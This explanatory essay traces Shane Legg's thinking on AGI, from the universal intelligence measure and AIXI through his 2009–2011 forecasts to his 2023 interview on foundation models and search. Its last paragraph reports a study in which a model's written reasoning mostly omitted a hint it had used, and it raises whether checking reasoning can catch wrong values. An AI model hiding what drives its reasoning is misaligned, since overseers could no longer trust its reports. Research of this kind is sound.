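# Shane Legg's route to AGI: from brain-inspired agents to foundation models

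## Legg's theory of intelligence before DeepMind

Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand, co-founded the London AI company DeepMind in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014, and Legg is now Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or filters spam. Since 2009, Legg has given 2028 as his estimate for when human-level AI will arrive. His account of how people would build it has partly changed since then.

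Legg came to the subject through mathematics. According to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, his master's thesis at Auckland was on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that does not involve the brain. He then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, and returned to academia in 2003, according to The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence*, a notice for a talk he gave in London in October 2009. He wrote his doctoral thesis in Switzerland under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and finished it in June 2008. He then won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and by 2009 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London.

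### The universal intelligence measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote that nobody really knows what intelligence is, and that the problem is worse for machines, whose senses and surroundings may be nothing like ours. After reviewing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They spent the rest of the paper turning this definition into an equation.

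An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, and the environment is whatever responds to those actions. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. This is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Legg and Hutter chose it because rewards can convey a goal without language. A tester can explain a goal to a person, but a dog has to be trained with rewards such as treats, and there is no reason to expect an arbitrary machine to understand an explanation any better than a dog does.

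Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. The player guesses how many will come up heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the time. If they are badly biased, a different guess is better, and an intelligent player would notice this after a while and switch.

A score also needs a rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 per cycle after that. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a time horizon themselves, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and the weighting of early and late rewards is then part of each environment's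 definition.

Legg and Hutter interpreted "a wide range of environments" to include every environment that a computer program can describe. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

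The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the thing in question. Each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.

In a toy example with two environments, one has a shortest program of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8, and the other has a shortest program of 10 bits and a weight of 1/1024. An agent that receives the full reward of 1 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other scores 0.125, while an agent that does the reverse scores about 0.001. Mastering one complicated task therefore adds very little to an agent's score. For this reason, *Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which cannot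 exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess, below a crude program that only records which actions led to reward after which observations.

Legg and Hutter were less sure where a person would come. Much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses, they noted, so a person's score might not be all that high next to some learning algorithms. (Legg's later test for AGI, from 2025, takes what people can typically do as its yardstick.)

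Nobody can compute Υ, because it depends on K. To establish K for an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. One can approach K from above by finding shorter programs, but without knowing how large the remaining gap is.

Legg and Hutter accepted this in exchange for a clean definition. The dependence on a reference machine is harder to accept. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the universal Turing machine chosen to run it. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one to the other. That is harmless for many theorems, but it can matter a great deal in a weighted sum, because a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024. In *An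 Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) give the example of a machine resembling the programming language Lisp. Such a machine gives more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, so agents that are good with lists score higher.

Legg and Hutter conceded in their 2007 paper that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the choice of machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argued that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". Because Hutter co-wrote the original definition, this criticism is hard to dismiss as an outsider's misreading.

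Critics also object to the simplicity weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One can accept both objections to the equation and still keep the informal definition.

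### AIXI, the perfect agent

The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work. In the late 1990s he described an ideal agent called AIXI, and the universal intelligence equation is in effect a scale with AIXI at the top. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), builds AIXI up from its parts.

The first part is prediction. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal predictor would continue a sequence of bits. It considers every computable hypothesis about the sequence's source and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's complexity, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. As bits arrive, hypotheses that predicted them badly lose weight, and the predictor forecasts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. After a long run of 1s, for example, a one-line program that prints 1s forever dominates the average.

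Solomonoff proved that this works remarkably well. He compared his predictor with one that already knows the true source. The expected squared differences between their forecasts, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most (ln 2 / 2) · K, where K is the complexity of the source. For a 10-bit source, the limit is about 3.5. Because the total is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero. In current terms, Solomonoff's predictor is an idealised generative model, one that learns the structure of its data well enough to predict or produce more of it.

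A predictor only watches, though, and an agent has to act. Hutter therefore extended the mixture of hypotheses from sequences to environments that respond to actions, and added search, the examination of many possible courses of action before choosing one. Leaving aside how the agent discounts later rewards, its choice in the first cycle is the action a₁ that maximises

Σ max Σ … max Σ (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) · ξ

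Each "max" stands for the agent's best action at a later step, and each "Σ" sums over the possible observations and rewards. ξ is the probability that the extended form of Solomonoff's method assigns to that whole course of events. AIXI runs through every possible future up to cycle m, in principle without limit, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It then observes the result, updates its predictions and searches again.

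Even with only two actions and two possible responses per cycle, AIXI must examine about a million futures to look ten cycles ahead, and each needs a probability that nobody can compute. Hutter nevertheless proved that AIXI converges to optimal behaviour in any environment where a general agent can do so at all. Leike and Hutter's later paper also undermines this part of the theory. They describe cases in which an unlucky choice of reference machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and conclude that its optimality is relative to that choice.

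The recipe calls for a very good predictor, a search over actions and a reward to maximise. It doesn't refer to the brain or specify what hardware or learning method should supply these parts. In 2023, Legg said that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, fit this theory.

### From the ideal to a machine

In 2008 Legg had no method for turning AIXI into a program that could run. His thesis shows that very powerful general predictors exist but must be complex, which rules out the hope of a short, elegant program that does nearly everything AIXI does. The abstract in Università della Svizzera italiana's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of his thesis defence, adds that Gödel incompleteness makes it impossible to prove that any specific algorithm is one of these very powerful predictors.

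The last chapter of Legg's thesis discusses how intelligent machines might come about. The approach closest to his own work was to scale down AIXI, but he admitted that no attempt had come close to realising the theory's power. Another possibility was artificial evolution, perhaps using the universal intelligence measure to select which candidates survive.

He discussed brain simulation at length. He argued that much of the brain handles functions such as breathing, hunger and movement, and that an AI could do without those parts. He thought the important parts were the neocortex, the brain's layered outer sheet, and two smaller structures, the thalamus and the hippocampus. The neocortex has nearly the same six-layer structure throughout, which suggested to him that one learning mechanism might serve for vision, language and planning. He cited an experiment in which researchers rewired newborn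 ferrets so that the visual cortex received signals from the ears and the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. Each region learned to process the signals it received.

He also roughly estimated the computing power needed. A human cortex has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵. He wrote that if his estimate was a hundred times too low, a powerful enough computer was another ten years away. This forecast covered only hardware. He gave no date for machine intelligence and said that breakthroughs in theory were impossible to predict.

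### The Singularity Summit of 2010

In August 2010 Legg gave a talk titled "Universal measures of intelligence" at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on advanced AI. According to notes from the audience, he presented a mathematical formula that he thought defined intelligence rigorously, with a term for Occam's razor. The universal intelligence formula fits that description. It scores only an agent's performance. According to the 2007 paper, if an agent performs well in a wide range of environments, it does not matter whether it looks intelligent on the inside.

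The new material was the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that a computer could run. According to the notes, it could automatically test AI programs in more than 1,000 environments. One person tried a small part of it, and the environments ranged from easy ones to ones that made no sense to a human at all. Legg was apparently still building the test, and much of the work dated from the week before.

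Legg and Veness published the details the following year, by which time Legg was affiliated with DeepMind Technologies. The test generates programs at random, bit by bit, and uses each one as an environment. A particular program of length ℓ appears with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs appear more often and the test needs no separate weighting for simplicity. The programs are written in a minimal language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction for randomness. The test discards any program that computes for too long in any cycle, so it doesn't have to determine whether the program would ever have stopped. A random bit determines whether the test reverses the sign of all the rewards, so an agent acting at random averages zero.

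They ran several learning programs through the test, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. On runs of 100,000 cycles, the programs ranked as expected. Random action scored lowest, followed by a program that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes, then increasingly capable versions of a standard reinforcement-learning method. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a limited model of its environment and samples possible futures instead of searching them all, scored highest. It lost its advantage on shorter runs, apparently because its richer model takes longer to learn. More search consistently raised its score. A longer memory of past events seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

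The test produced the ordering everyone expected, which is reassuring but only weak evidence that it measures intelligence. Legg and Veness acknowledged that no experiment could confirm that it does. Their only evidence on the problem of the reference machine was that small changes to their eight-symbol language left the results much the same, and they had not tried a different language.

Demis Hassabis, then a research fellow at the Gatsby unit and soon to be Legg's co-founder, gave the talk about the brain at that Summit. In an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He meant the brain's algorithms, such as those that let a person go from seeing an image to having a concept of a city, and he expected to implement them quite differently in silicon. He thought copying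 the brain neuron by neuron was at least 50 years away from producing AGI. Legg had viewed that approach more favourably in his thesis. Legg also joined a panel on narrow and general intelligence with the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI.

By 2010 Legg was also publicly estimating when AGI might arrive. His estimates spread probability over many years. People can summarise such a forecast by its mode (the most likely year), its median (the year by which the chance reaches 50%) or its mean (the average of all the years, weighted by probability). Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and 20% each for 2040, 2050 and 2100. The mode is 2030, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2050.

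## The forecasts of 2009 to 2011: the brain as a source of design hints

Legg published his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, on his blog in December 2009, at the end of a year in which he had encountered far more neuroscience than ever before. His oldest prediction, which he had held since 1999, was that human-level AGI would arrive around 2025, and this time he also gave his reasons.

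### Computing power

Legg started with hardware, plotting the speed of the world's fastest computers over the previous 50 years. He used their scores on LINPACK, a benchmark that measures how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations. He extended the line to about 10¹⁸ operations per second (an exaflop) by 2020, and to 10²⁰ before 2030 even if growth slowed somewhat after 2020. An exaflop is a hundred times his thesis's estimate for the human cortex.

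One reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock frequency. At a tenth of the frequency, 100 cores use the same power as one full-speed core and together do ten times the work, provided the problem splits into many small parts. The brain fits this pattern, since neurons fire only hundreds of times a second, and graphics chips were moving toward it. Legg had also read that such chips could train large neural networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

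He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. The main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would still help, because researchers could try more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

### Reinforcement learning in the brain

Legg turned to the brain for the algorithms, because he thought it had "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Perception and action are organised in layers that deal with increasingly long stretches of time, other machinery handles precise movement, and a reinforcement-learning system lies underneath. He described that system as essentially a type of temporal difference learning.

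This is a way of learning to predict reward without waiting to see how everything turns out. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward will follow each situation. When it moves from situation s to the next one, s′, and receives a reward r, it corrects the earlier estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner expects now (counting the reward it has just received) and what it expected a moment ago. The parameter α sets how far each error moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards.

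Suppose a monkey hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let the estimates for the tone and the light both start at 0. On the first trial, only the estimate for the light rises, to 0.5, because the juice comes straight after the light. On the second trial, the estimate for the tone rises to 0.25, because the light that follows it now has an estimate of 0.5, and the estimate for the light rises to 0.75. With repetition, the prediction moves back to the earliest reliable sign of juice.

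In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that dopamine neurons behave much like this error signal. They fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. After training they fire at the tone instead, and if the juice doesn't come, their firing drops. Peter Dayan, Legg's supervisor at the Gatsby unit, helped make that connection, and Legg recommended his papers to readers who wanted to catch up.

Some evidence favoured a version of reinforcement learning called actor-critic, in which one component learns how good each situation is and another learns what to do. Other evidence favoured Q-learning or Sarsa, which both learn a value for each action. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will come next, while Sarsa uses the action that the learner actually takes. Legg expected the evidence to become clearer within a year or so.

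He also mentioned that the brain learns in both model-free and model-based ways. A model-free learner stores the value of each action from past experience and repeats what has worked well. A model-based learner works out where each action would lead. Drummond and Niv (2024) illustrate the difference with people who have moved house and absent-mindedly take the turn to their old address. Habit takes little mental effort but is slow to adjust to the move, whereas planning takes more effort but gets the route right at once. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control*, which Dayan co-wrote, attributes habit to a system associated with dopamine and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and planning to one located loosely in the prefrontal regions. In this model, the brain relies on whichever system's predictions are less uncertain at the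 time.

Legg had asked leading researchers whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the human brain within ten years. They said they would, and that they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

### The cortex

He was much less hopeful about the cortex, "the really tough nut to crack". Neuroscientists would soon have more detailed wiring diagrams, but he didn't find these very enlightening by themselves. Watching the cortex in action would help more, but this was hard to do, and somebody would still have to make sense of the recordings. He suspected that for at least five years, and probably longer, neuroscientists studying the cortex would be of little use to people building AGI.

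Legg looked to machine learning to get around the problem. He guessed that within ten years it would produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" powerful enough to fill the role of the cortex in an AGI. Such a model would learn to predict its input over time at several levels, as a listener predicts sounds, words and the general meaning of a sentence.

Legg listed several candidates. A deep belief network is a stack of layers, each of which learns, without labels, the patterns in the layer below. After training on handwritten digits, it can produce new ones. Slow feature analysis looks for things that change slowly while the raw input changes fast, such as the identity of an object as it moves across a camera's view. In liquid or echo state computation, the input activates a fixed, tangled network, and only the final step, reading out an answer, is learned. Legg liked how much this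 last method achieved with such a simple design, and suspected that some processing in the brain might work in a similar way.

This was a bold guess in 2009, when neural networks were still attracting attention for reading handwritten digits. It also means Legg's route was only partly brain-inspired, because he expected neuroscience to explain the reward system but engineers to develop the hardest component without waiting for neuroscience.

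Someone who had heard Legg at a London meetup gave a more optimistic account of his view. According to this person, reverse engineering a mind was looking much easier than expected because the functional units are groups of neurons running algorithms that AI researchers would recognise. This fits what Legg wrote about reinforcement learning but not what he wrote about the cortex. Another person who had discussed the subject with him complained that he had not answered some significant objections.

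### What a hint is worth

In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a reader said he had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg answered that people had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He argued that because it plays an important role in the brain, it can be an important part of a design that works. Other hints he cited were the brain's switching between model-based and model-free learning and its internal rewards for informative cues. As hints accumulate, he wrote, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially".

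The brain is proof that at least one working design exists. If each hint rules out half of the remaining designs that the brain might be using, ten hints leave about one in a thousand and twenty leave about one in a million. In practice, hints overlap and some rule out very little, so the possibilities would narrow more slowly.

Legg's wording also limits his claim. Hints narrow the search for one working design, but they don't rule out others. Even if an engineer followed every hint correctly, somebody else could reach AGI first with a design that looks nothing like a brain.

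He gave a talk on this theme in Oxford on 10 March 2010. According to the abstract in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), 20 years of neuroscience had produced fragments of a "fascinating system architecture" with useful design insights for AGI. He thought that copying a brain outright, which was a different project, would take longer. In the comments on Legg's *The Teenies* (2010), a post predicting developments in the coming decade, he guessed that hardware able to simulate something the size of a brain would exist in 15 to 25 years, but that nobody would be able to scan a brain in enough detail to use it, since a wiring diagram doesn't give the strengths of the synapses.

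### The Halloween scenario

Legg had already put these expectations together in a talk at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. Wood (2009), who was in the audience, described the talk in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. On the last slide, Legg assumed that in the early 2020s petaflop desktop computers (10¹⁵ operations per second) would be widely available, researchers would have powerful algorithms like deep belief networks, and they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well.

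Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on brain-like AGI architectures, and that some would get promising results and be given time on supercomputers, which by then would be exaflop machines. The nightmare was that there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes. Wood warned that an almost human-level algorithm that ran on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on a machine a thousand times faster.

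Legg didn't think researchers could solve AI safety before human-level AI was developed. In a written Q&A in 2011, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem because nobody agreed on how such an AI would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

### The dates and the objections to them

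Legg put numbers on his forecast three times in these years.

| Date | Forecast for roughly human-level AI |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Mode about 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011 Q&A | 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011 | Log-normal distribution with mean 2028 and mode 2025 |

A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve. Here its long tail extends towards later years, so the mean comes after the mode. Legg said in 2009 that the probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040 had raised the mean, and that he had not become more pessimistic. Both 2011 forecasts assumed that no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, would happen first.

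Legg first gave 2028 as a mean, then as a median in the Q&A. The difference is small, because the median of a log-normal distribution lies between its mode and its mean. The forecasts for later years are harder to reconcile. The 2009 range left at most a 10% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2036, while his Q&A answers left a 10% chance that it would not arrive by 2050. Legg wrote at the end of 2011 that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, but his answers in the Q&A were noticeably less confident.

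Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the future of AI, had objected to this confidence in the 2009 comments. He doubted that most people of comparable ability and knowledge would cluster their predictions as tightly. If they didn't, Shulman argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and thought about the growth of computing power. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that selection bias was quite likely, both in whom he asked and in who chose to study all three subjects.

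Shulman then reported that Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with expertise in AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly, above all with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, a field Legg thought unlikely to help much with AGI and usually found shaky and speculative. Pressed on this, he admitted that he hadn't had much exposure to it.

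Shulman had the stronger argument. Agreement among people who share one's interests is weak support for a narrow range, and a low opinion of Tenenbaum's discipline doesn't explain why his date would be wrong. Survey results from the period also depended heavily on who answered. In a poll of 60 participants at a 2011 conference on AGI, nearly half expected AGI before 2030, close to Legg's own figure (AI Impacts, 2018). Among 26 contributors to an American volume on converging technologies, the median date for AI equivalent to the human brain was 2085. Armstrong and Sotala analysed such predictions in 2012 and found that experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts.

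### How the early forecasts turned out

The hardware forecast for 2020 was close. Japan's Fugaku led the LINPACK ranking at the end of that year with 0.44 exaflops, and the American machine Frontier passed one exaflop in May 2022. Growth has since fallen well below Legg's projection. The leader in November 2026 runs at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Reaching 10²⁰ flops before 2030 would require a machine about 45 times faster.

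However, LINPACK uses 64-bit arithmetic, and neural networks can train at much lower precision. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size companies were building by 2024, has a peak of about 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. AI developers therefore got the computing power that Legg expected, but from machines that his graph did not track. Desktop computers fell short of the Halloween scenario. Two of Nvidia's best consumer graphics cards of 2022 together reach about a sixth of a petaflop in the 32-bit arithmetic that Legg used for desktops.

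On 31 December 2011 Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learnt, and to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do each of these things in a rudimentary way, but no well-known system combined them.

DeepMind's Gato came closest in 2022. This single neural network could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It didn't process sound, and it learned mostly by imitating recorded examples, with limited success on unfamiliar tasks. Gato arguably met the forecast two to three years late, and not quite completely. A serious attempt might have succeeded by 2019, but that is speculation.

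In the Q&A, Legg had named a different milestone, a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it understood from one to another. He thought human-level AI would be getting close after that. By 2015, DeepMind's best-known early system had learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, but it trained a new network for each game, so it met the milestone's learning requirement but not its transfer requirement.

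Legg's experts were partly right about the brain's reward system. Temporal difference learning was still the leading account of dopamine in 2020, when researchers at DeepMind and Harvard reported that different dopamine neurons seem to predict different possible amounts of reward, rather than all predicting the average. But in 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the whole account, arguing that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to its likely cause. Researchers did not settle the choice between actor-critic, Q-learning and Sarsa within a year or so.

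Legg predicted in *The Teenies* that the cortex would probably still be poorly understood in 2020, and neuroscientists still had no agreed account of what it computes by then. He was also right that more groups would start well-funded AGI projects from 2015 onwards and still be nowhere near human level by 2020. He was too cautious about narrower skills such as face recognition. He thought removing its last errors would seem to need a major breakthrough and that its use would stay limited to cases where mistakes don't matter much, but by 2017 people were unlocking their phones with it.

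He guessed the right kind of model to replace the cortex but the wrong specific methods. Deep belief networks and the other methods he named dropped out of the leading systems. Transformers replaced them, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translation and that owes little to neuroscience. Transformers trained to predict the next piece of a text are generative models of sequences, and by 2019 they were writing passable paragraphs. The groups that led the field in the early 2020s mostly enlarged these models rather than building the brain-like architectures of the Halloween scenario. The idea in Legg's first hint did find a use in these models. In 2022 OpenAI turned a language model into ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning, using an actor-critic algorithm.

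## The 2023 interview: foundation models plus search

DeepMind spent most of its first decade on agents that learned by playing games. It followed its Atari system with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and then AlphaZero, which in 2017 reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games. The next big advance came from a rival, OpenAI, whose 2020 model GPT-3, a very large text predictor, could attempt tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. ChatGPT brought such a model to the public in November 2022. In February of that year, Legg appeared on DeepMind's podcast. In the excerpts collected in *DeepMind* (2022), he recalled that ten or twelve years earlier researchers would roll their eyes at the idea of AGI and walk away, and that some of them later applied to DeepMind for jobs. He had always felt that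 the chance was about 50-50 "somewhere around 2030-ish". He said AGI might come within a decade, and if not, then in perhaps three.

His colleagues disagreed about the route to AGI. In the same episode, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, argued that reinforcement learning alone might achieve it. Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, asked where a reward rich enough to drive that learning would come from. Silver answered that almost any reward might work if the environment was complex enough, though he could not guarantee that a powerful enough algorithm existed.

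In October 2023, twenty months later, Legg started from prediction instead. In the interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to measure progress towards AGI, what current models lacked and why he expected AGI around 2028. Legg defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more. He thought no single test would be enough to identify it, so he wanted a broad suite of tests with known human scores. After a machine had passed them, people would look for any ordinary cognitive task it still failed. Once they could no longer find one, he would say "we're probably there".

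This bar also dealt with an old problem in his theory. The universal intelligence measure depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, and Legg told Patel that this had never been resolved. He suggested choosing one that favours environments like the ones people live in, since human intelligence is known to be possible and powerful. That gives up some of the universality he had wanted in 2007, but it makes the measure usable for testing.

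### A very good predictor

Patel pointed out that Legg's thesis had suggested measuring intelligence by how well a system fills in missing words, which is close to how developers train language models. Legg agreed that events had followed his thesis closely. Hutter's AIXI starts with an ideal predictor and adds search and a reward signal to make it an agent. Legg called foundation models "incredibly good sequence predictors" that compress the world. If so, much of the problem is already solved, and a powerful general agent is "just sort of another step".

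The link between prediction and compression is exact. A predictor that assigns probability p to the next symbol can be used to store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol assigned a probability of 1 in 2 takes 1 bit, and one assigned a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Training a language model lowers the average number of bits per symbol over a huge body of text, which makes the model a better compressor.

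A month before the interview, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, Hutter among them, had tested how far this generalises in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Their language model Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43% of their original size, against 59% for the standard image format PNG. It also beat a standard format for audio. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which would swamp the savings on any ordinary collection of files. Still, a model that had learned only to continue text would have no obvious reason to do well on pixels, and this one did. (Hutter and Legg are still collaborators, and both are authors of Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*.)

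The comparison with AIXI is weaker on efficiency. Solomonoff's predictor needs very little data, as Legg noted, while language models train on trillions of tokens, or pieces of words. He replied that they do learn quickly from the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. He didn't discuss another weakness in the analogy, which is that AIXI predicts the consequences of its possible actions, while a language model mostly predicts what a person would write next. Turning this ability into reliable predictions about the consequences of the model's own actions may take more than one step.

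### What search added in AlphaGo

Patel brought up *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argues that learning and search are the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. Legg thought language models, which already used learning, needed search as well, and he gave Move 37 as an example.

AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, and professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind's team later found that the program had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Legg argued that the move could not have come from imitating human games. The program rated it unlikely but plausible, and search then showed that it was very good.

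AlphaGo had one neural network that suggested moves, which had learned from about 30 million positions in human games, and another that estimated who was winning. Its search played out thousands of possible continuations, choosing at each point the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability that the first network gave the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term shrinks for a move each time the search tries it, so the search eventually tries the moves it has neglected.

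Suppose there are only two moves, with probabilities of 99.99% and 0.01%, and both look even, so Q is 0 for each. The search will try the first about 10,000 times before it tries the second. If the second then leads to good positions, its Q rises and the search returns to it repeatedly, whereas a program that always played the most probable move would never try it.

Legg's account leaves out the role of reinforcement learning in AlphaGo's search. The network that evaluated positions had learned from games AlphaGo played against itself, so the search depended partly on reinforcement learning to identify good outcomes. Learning and search were even harder to separate in a later version, AlphaGo Zero. During training, it searched at every move and adjusted its network to predict the results of the search. A network trained this way can learn much of what search discovers and then use it without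 searching. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Though far weaker than the full program, the network alone was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo with search.

Legg applied the lesson to language models. He said they could blend things, such as Harry Potter in the style of a Kanye West rap, but were mimicking human ingenuity. He didn't think systems would "truly step beyond their training data" without powerful search. He thought another DeepMind success, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was unlikely to lead to AGI.

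### Memory, reasoning and video

Legg returned to the brain to explain what else models lacked. He said a model's context window resembles working memory, and its weights, the numbers that training slowly adjusts, resemble the synapses of the cortex. Between the two, people have episodic memory, which depends on the hippocampus and rapidly stores specific events, such as a conversation they will remember the next day. Longer context windows partly made up for models' lack of episodic memory, but Legg expected the real solution to require new architecture, not only larger models.

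Legg argued that learning a name in one hearing and learning deep patterns over a lifetime are different, conflicting optimisation problems. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly made a similar argument about the brain in 1995. Changing a neural network's weights sharply to store one new fact tends to damage what it has already learned, because the same weights hold many memories. Small changes avoid the damage but need many repetitions. In their account, the brain stores a new event quickly in the hippocampus and replays it to the cortex over time. Legg allowed that one system might do both kinds of learning. He used neuroscience much more specifically here than he did when discussing search. The example is a hint in the sense of his 2009 post, because the brain's solution shows one design that works.

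Legg discussed step-by-step reasoning in connection with safety. He compared sampling an answer from a foundation model to blurting out the first thing that comes to mind, or what psychologists call System 1. Developers could adjust those first reactions with feedback, but he likened this to poking a very complicated distribution at many separate points. He also wanted a System 2 that would list the available actions, use a model of the world to predict their consequences, and judge each action against ethical principles.

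Patel objected that a system can understand ethics without adopting the right ones. A model that has read Mao understands Maoist ethics too. Legg answered that people should specify the principles and then keep checking the system's reasoning and decisions, which he thought more robust than just rewarding good behaviour. This doesn't resolve Patel's objection, because checking can reveal that a system has the wrong values without giving it the right ones. Checking may also miss things. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint they had slipped into a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

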